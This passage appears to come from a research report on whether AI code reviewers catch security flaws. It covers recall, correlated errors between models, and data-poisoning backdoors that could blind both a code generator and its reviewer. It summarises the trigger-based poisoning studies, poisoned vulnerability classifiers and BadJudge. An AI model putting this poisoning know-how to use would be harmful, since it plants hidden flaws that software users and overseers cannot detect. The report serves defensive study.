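Mozilla's results suggest that its earlier search missed many vulnerabilities. Mozilla found 271 in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Two releases are unlikely to have added that many new flaws, so most of the 271 were probably already in Firefox 148. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference.

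*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) gives a rough estimate of recall by comparing Google's agent Big Sleep with Fuzzilli on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer, a tool that generates huge numbers of test programs and checks for failures. Both tools automatically check newly added code, so the comparison closely resembles reviewing changes, except that the changes have already been merged. Between April and September 2026, Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities that led to a fix, and Fuzzilli found 37.

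The two tools had a 25% overlap. If that is the share of all the distinct vulnerabilities that both tools found, the number they shared, $x$, satisfies

$$\frac{x}{45 + 37 - x} = 0.25 \qquad \text{so} \qquad x \approx 16$$

Big Sleep would then have caught about 16 of the fuzzer's 37 finds, or 44%. Groß warns that matching reports in this way tends to underestimate the overlap, and separate experiments on flaws reported since 2023 put it at about 60%. At that rate, Big Sleep would have caught about 31 of the 37, or 83%. Even on the higher estimate, it would have missed about one in six of the fuzzer's finds, although it found more real vulnerabilities than the specialised fuzzer did.

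The flaws that agents discover are also an unrepresentative sample. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes an analysis by Google's threat researchers, who found that half of the flaws probably discovered by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. The researchers think this is largely because companies often use their agents on infrastructure and other sensitive code. A pull-request reviewer, by contrast, has to judge every change it receives.

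### HoF-Bench and the value of repeated searches

A search for unknown flaws can also examine the same code many times, while a pull request may get only one review. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) measured how much repetition helps. It tested whether ten small, cheap models could rediscover 95 published CVEs in eight open-source projects. AISLE, which sells vulnerability detection and employs the researchers, had first found these flaws with its own analyser.

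GPT-5.6 luna had the best result, finding 65 of the 95 flaws (68%) in at least one of four passes. The three extra passes added about 12 to 20 flaws to each of the ten models' totals, so GPT-5.6 luna found roughly 45 to 53, or about half of the 95, in a single pass.

If every flaw had the same chance $p$ of being found in each pass, and the passes were independent, the share found after $k$ passes would be

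$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.5$, four passes would find about 94% of the flaws, or 89 of 95. The model actually found 65, because some flaws are easy to find on every pass and others are hard to find on any. Repetition helps most with the flaws in between. The expected total from running four different models once each was 68 flaws, slightly more than the best model found in four passes.

Simecek and colleagues made the search easier by telling each model which one to seven files to examine, always including the vulnerable one. They also used only flaws that AISLE's AI analyser had already found, so the models' recall on all the flaws in these projects is probably lower. A frontier model might do better, but they did not test one as a reviewer. They used GPT-5.6 terra as the judge and did not check its verdicts by hand.

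The results depended heavily on the programming language. With a short briefing about the code, the median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, 63% in PHP and 31% in C. Nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed in this setting were in C. Earlier results also suggested that models review C less accurately than Java or Python.

More passes also produce more findings to review. The models reported between three and four distinct findings for each known flaw they found without the briefing, and about four with it. Nobody checked the extra findings, so some may be real flaws. A team that runs several passes on every pull request should expect to catch more flaws, but it needs someone to sort the findings before the change merges.

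## Whether reviewer and generator miss the same flaws

A model reviewer adds little protection if it accepts the same flaws that the generator writes. This could happen for three reasons. Language models may make similar mistakes even without an attack. If an attacker plants insecure code in public sources, a generator trained on them may reproduce the planted pattern, and a reviewer trained on them may accept it. A poisoned generator may also miss the flaw when asked to review its own code.

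Researchers have measured on a large scale how similar ordinary models' mistakes are, though mostly outside security. For poisoned models, they have measured only some of the steps. Limited searches found no study that gave poisoned suggestions to a reviewer with the same poison in its training data.

### Models that give the same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. They used hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards.

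| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

When two models both got a question wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. The published regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of the questions that both got wrong. Choosing a reviewer from another company may therefore do little to avoid shared mistakes if both models are strong.

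Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and a mistake in the answer key would look like an error that many models share. The measure also doesn't work for yes-or-no verdicts, because two reviewers that are both wrong always give the same verdict. The relevant measure for code review is how often both are wrong about the same item.

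A measure called error consistency captures this. It compares how often two models are both right or both wrong ($c_{\text{obs}}$) with how often that would happen by chance ($c_{\text{exp}}$), given their accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}} \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$, the overlap expected by chance, is 82%. A $k$ of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and a $k$ of 1 means the models are right and wrong on exactly the same items.

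Goel, Strüber and colleagues extended this measure to multiple-choice questions in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each one only with similarly accurate models from other developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

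The team also had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The average correlation between marks and similarity was 0.84, and it remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after the team controlled for the accuracy of the model being marked. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

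A judge that accepts a wrong answer because it would have given the same answer resembles a reviewer that passes a flaw it would have written. But Goel and colleagues note that they found a correlation without establishing its cause, and neither study tested code review.

### Overlapping misses in security reviews

The published counts from two tests in the previous section are enough to calculate error consistency for security reviewers. These are Yang and colleagues' test on changes to open-source projects and Snyk's comparison of its scanner with Claude Code.

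| Pair | Flaws | Missed by the first | Missed by the second | Missed by both | Expected by chance | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 sol and GPT-5.6 sol | 265 | 63 | 117 | 59 | 28 | 0.50 |
| Snyk Code and Claude Code | 108 | 19 | 23 | 7 | 4 | 0.17 |

GPT-5.6 sol found 56% of all the flaws but only four of the 63 (6%) that GPT-6 sol missed, so it would have been nearly useless as a second reviewer for GPT-6 sol. Claude Code's recall dropped much less, from 79% overall to 63% (12 of 19) on the flaws that Snyk's scanner missed.

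This suggests a different kind of tool is a better second check than an older model from the same company. But the two tests used different code and scoring, and neither row compares models from different companies.

Simecek and colleagues gave ten models a short briefing, and all ten missed the same nine C flaws. If each model had the median recall on C, 31%, and their misses were independent, all ten would miss only about 2% of the C flaws ($0.69^{10}$). That would be fewer than three flaws even if all 95 in the test were in C. Across all languages, all ten models missed 11 flaws with the briefing and 16 without it.

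Models can miss the same flaws without having had similar training, because some flaws are hard for any reviewer. Every model missed some subtle errors in how curl tracks certificate checks, while every model found an SQL injection in the medical records program OpenEMR. Among 37 authorisation and authentication flaws, an average of 8.1 models found each JavaScript flaw, compared with 5.8 for PHP and 3.0 for C. If the models had simply learned to treat missing authorisation as normal, the language should not have mattered so much.

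In the Airbnb results, all three agents missed the same four classes of flaw, but Sonnet 4.6 flagged the unsafe YAML call that GPT-5.5 had read and not reported.

### Generators that write the same flaws

Whether a reviewer accepts what a generator writes also depends on whether different generators make the same mistakes, so overlap between two reviewers does not prove that it will. Kahn and Hastings gave three assistants identical prompts and found only three vulnerabilities that were unique to one of them. For instance, every script for sending email was open to template injection, and an attacker could make every web scraper request addresses it should not reach. But Claude Code produced all the findings, so some of the consistency may come from the reviewer.

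In *SPLASH*, Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 899 programming tasks, ran a security test on each program, and analyzed the programs that worked. The task explained 57% of the variation in whether a program was insecure, and the choice of model explained only 6%. When a program was insecure, all of the same model's other working attempts at the task with the same settings were also insecure 86% of the time, although only 37% of working programs were insecure overall.

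Generators therefore do share weaknesses, but some of their shared failures occur because a security test checks a requirement that the prompt never mentions. The prompt omitted the requirement in 98% of the tasks about limits on resource use, where a program might fail because it accepts a larger input than the test allows. A reviewer given only the prompt and the code has no information about the limit either.

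*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that because a generator and a reviewer from the same model family both reason from the code alone, the share of flaws that gets past two such checks approaches the share that gets past one. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) wants agents to replace mandatory human review but also accepts that models from one family may have correlated blind spots. Neither paper measures the effect.

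### Poison that reaches two models

For two models to share a planted blind spot, the same poisoned material must affect both. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to affect a model. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. 100 such documents were not enough, but 250 made models of every size produce gibberish in response to the trigger. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

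The result makes it more plausible that the same poisoned training data could affect both generator and reviewer. An attacker would not need to target a particular company, since a few hundred web pages could compromise both a small completion model and a large reviewer if the companies training them each collected those pages.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for backdoors that make a model write insecure code. Earlier work had found these harder to create than backdoors that make a model produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In another of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

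A backdoor in the reviewer may also stay inactive because the reviewer never sees the trigger. Tran and colleagues used the style of the prompt as the trigger. In one test, their poisoned generator wrote code with improper input validation for 90.9% of prompts with the trigger and 5.8% of prompts without it. The original model's rate on prompts without the trigger was 3.4%. A reviewer with the same backdoor would read the finished code under a different prompt, so it might behave normally unless the programmer's own code was included and still had that style.

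### Reviewers trained on poisoned verdicts

Attackers can control a reviewer if they can alter its training examples. *Measuring Impacts of Poisoning on Model Parameters and Embeddings* (2024) reports results for two small vulnerability classifiers trained on Devign. Attack success is the share of inputs containing the trigger that get the verdict the attacker wants.

| Classifier | Accuracy, clean training | Accuracy, poisoned training | Attack success |
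|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 63.3% | 60.4% | 99.1% |
| CodeT5 | 64.0% | 63.1% | 98.1% |

The poisoned classifiers did almost as well as the clean ones on ordinary code, so an accuracy test would probably not have revealed the attack. *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (2022) reports an average attack success rate of 98.3% across several tasks, including defect detection, again with little loss of accuracy. One of its triggers was dead code, lines that never affect what the program does. A reviewer could see such a trigger because it is part of the code.

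Larger judges are vulnerable too. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considered an attacker who controls both the model that writes answers and the model that scores them. Poisoning 1% of the judge's training data tripled the score of the attacker's model. Poisoning 10% made a filter for toxic prompts classify them as harmless 89% of the time. Merging models removed nearly all of the effect. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that a small, constant number of poisoned examples could plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, regardless of the size of its training set.

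All of these attacks changed training examples that included a judgment, such as code with a label or an answer with a score. Poisoned public code normally has no judgment attached, so an insecure function in a repository can teach a model to write that function without teaching it to label the function safe as a reviewer.

Public code contains many copies of common mistakes, and models that repeat these mistakes can often still recognise them in review. In the self-review test on generated code, models flagged 70 of 89 of their own flawed files, although the test included no safe code. But public text also contains many warnings about common mistakes. If an attacker plants a rare pattern that nobody has written about, the reviewer has no such warnings to learn from.

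### A poisoned generator as its own reviewer

The distinction between writing and judging also applies when one model does both. Poisoned training data makes the model more likely to write insecure code after certain requests, but a review depends on how likely the model is to answer "vulnerable" when shown that code. The model may still have learned from textbooks and security advisories why the code is dangerous, and the review prompt may bring out that knowledge.

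SPLASH shows how far the two can diverge in an ordinary model. It gives a finished program to an auditor model under two prompts. One asks for a security review "as an attacker would", and the other for a review of readability and style. Both tell the model to repeat the code unchanged if nothing needs fixing. Instead of letting the model answer, SPLASH reads off the probability that it would reproduce each token of the existing program:

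$$d_t = \log p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{style review}) - \log p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{security review})$$

A high value means that the model is less likely to copy the token when prompted to look for vulnerabilities. In one example, DeepSeek-Coder had written a calculator that passes the user's text to Python's `eval`, which runs it as code. The program's own next token after `eval` had a probability of 51% under the style prompt but less than 1% under the security prompt, where the auditor instead predicted a call to a safer parser. The difference in log probability is at least $\ln(0.51/0.01) \approx 3.9$. SPLASH adds up the positive values within each statement and uses the highest total as the program's score.

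Rahman and colleagues used these scores to choose among up to six programs that one model had written for the same task, where at least one program was secure and at least one was not. A random choice was secure 54.0% of the time. The chosen program was secure 67.5% of the time when each model audited its own programs, and 74.3% when Qwen2.5-Coder-32B audited all of them. Asking the Qwen model whether each program was vulnerable worked about as well, at 74.2%.

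The gap between self-review and outside review seems to exist mostly because small models are weak reviewers. The table shows how often each choice was secure for six of the generators.

| Generator | Random choice | Reviewed by itself | Reviewed by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 56% | 50% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 53% | 76% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 61% | 77% |
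| Qwen3.6-27B | 57% | 68% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 54% | 74% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 56% | 72% | 72% |

DeepSeek-Coder-33B judged its own programs almost as well as the Qwen auditor did. The auditor also had no obvious trouble with code from related models. It beat random choice by 28 points on code from each of the two smaller Qwen2.5 models, compared with 23 points on DeepSeek-Coder-33B's code and 16 on its own. Each figure comes from only 68 to 145 choices, so small differences are unreliable.

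This test leaves out the tasks on which every attempt was insecure, where a blind spot is most likely. A second test, without that restriction, checked whether the highest-scoring statement in each of about 4,000 insecure programs was the flawed one. Models found the flawed statement in their own code 51% of the time and the Qwen auditor did so 58% of the time, compared with 9% for a random order. But these programs were all known to be flawed, and the test covered only flaws that a scanner could locate.

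Deciding whether a single program is insecure was much harder. When each method was allowed to flag 12% of secure programs, SPLASH with the Qwen auditor caught 32% of the insecure ones, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 21%, and the scanners caught 18%. These rates are probably low partly because requirements were missing from the prompts.

Rahman and colleagues generated code with ordinary released models and two agents built on such models, none of which was deliberately poisoned. Their results support the argument that a model can write a flaw and still recognise it, but they do not show that a poisoned model can do the same.

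Poisoning could weaken this comparison between prompts by making the planted code likely under any prompt. In a hypothetical example, poisoning raises the probability of the unsafe `eval` token to 60% under the style prompt and 40% under the security prompt. The difference in log-probability then falls from at least 3.9 to $\ln(0.60/0.40) \approx 0.4$, and the flaw almost disappears from the score. If poisoning raised the probability only under the style prompt, the flaw would stand out as much as before. An attacker could also target the model's judgement directly by planting comments or reviews that describe the insecure pattern as safe.

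Researchers could test whether reviewer and generator miss the same flaws by giving the same vulnerable functions and their fixed versions to three reviewers: a poisoned generator, the clean model it came from, and a related model trained on the same poisoned data. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* addresses the related problem of detecting whether a generator is poisoned. The study in which DeepSeek-R1 reviewed GPT-4o's code under attack comes close to the proposed test, and the reviewer found 71% of the flaws. But the poison was in the material GPT-4o retrieved, so neither model had learned it in training.

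### How many flaws two reviewers would pass

A hypothetical example shows how a shared blind spot could increase the number of flaws a reviewer misses. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 poisoned suggestions, all vulnerable. A reviewer with 80% recall would pass 200 of them. If the reviewer's recall were 10% on 500 suggestions in a shared blind spot and still 80% on the other 500, it would pass 450 of the first group and 100 of the second, or 550 in total.

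| Reviewers | Ordinary flaws passed, of 500 | Blind-spot flaws passed, of 500 | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, without the blind spot | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| One, with the blind spot | 100 | 450 | 550 |
| Two with the blind spot, missing the same flaws in it | 20 | 450 | 470 |
| Two with the blind spot, missing flaws in it independently | 20 | 405 | 425 |
| One with the blind spot and one independent reviewer without it | 20 | 90 | 110 |

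Adding a second reviewer with the same blind spot stops only 80 to 125 more flaws, while adding an independent reviewer with 80% recall both inside and outside that blind spot stops 440 more.

More generally, if two reviewers each miss a share $m$ of the flaws and have an error consistency of $k$ on them, the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + k\,m(1-m)$$

With 80% recall, $m$ is 0.2. Two such reviewers would both miss 40 of 1,000 flaws if $k$ were 0, 120 if it were 0.5 and 200 if it were 1. The claim in *The Specification as Quality Gate* that a second correlated check adds almost nothing is therefore true only when $k$ is close to 1. The two GPT models had a $k$ of about 0.5, but the older one added little because its recall was lower.

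A value of 0.5 also does not show why reviewers overlap. In the example, the two reviewers that independently miss blind-spot flaws have a $k$ of about 0.49 only because the same half of the flaws is hard for both.

Researchers have found that clean reviewers miss many of the same flaws, that a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor in models of different sizes, and that false labels can corrupt a classifier. The claim that poisoned public code would plant the same insecure pattern in both a generator and a reviewer is an inference, and the claim that the reviewer would then pass it is a further inference. The size of the blind spot and the 10% recall within it are pure assumptions.

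A rule-based scanner cannot learn this blind spot from public code, because people write its rules. Semgrep's recall in Improta's experiment was roughly 60%. If a scanner caught 60% of the flaws and missed the rest independently of the model, it would cut the 550 passed suggestions to 220, fewer than a second model with the same blind spot would leave. An attacker who knows the scanner's rules could reduce that benefit by planting flaws the rules do not cover.
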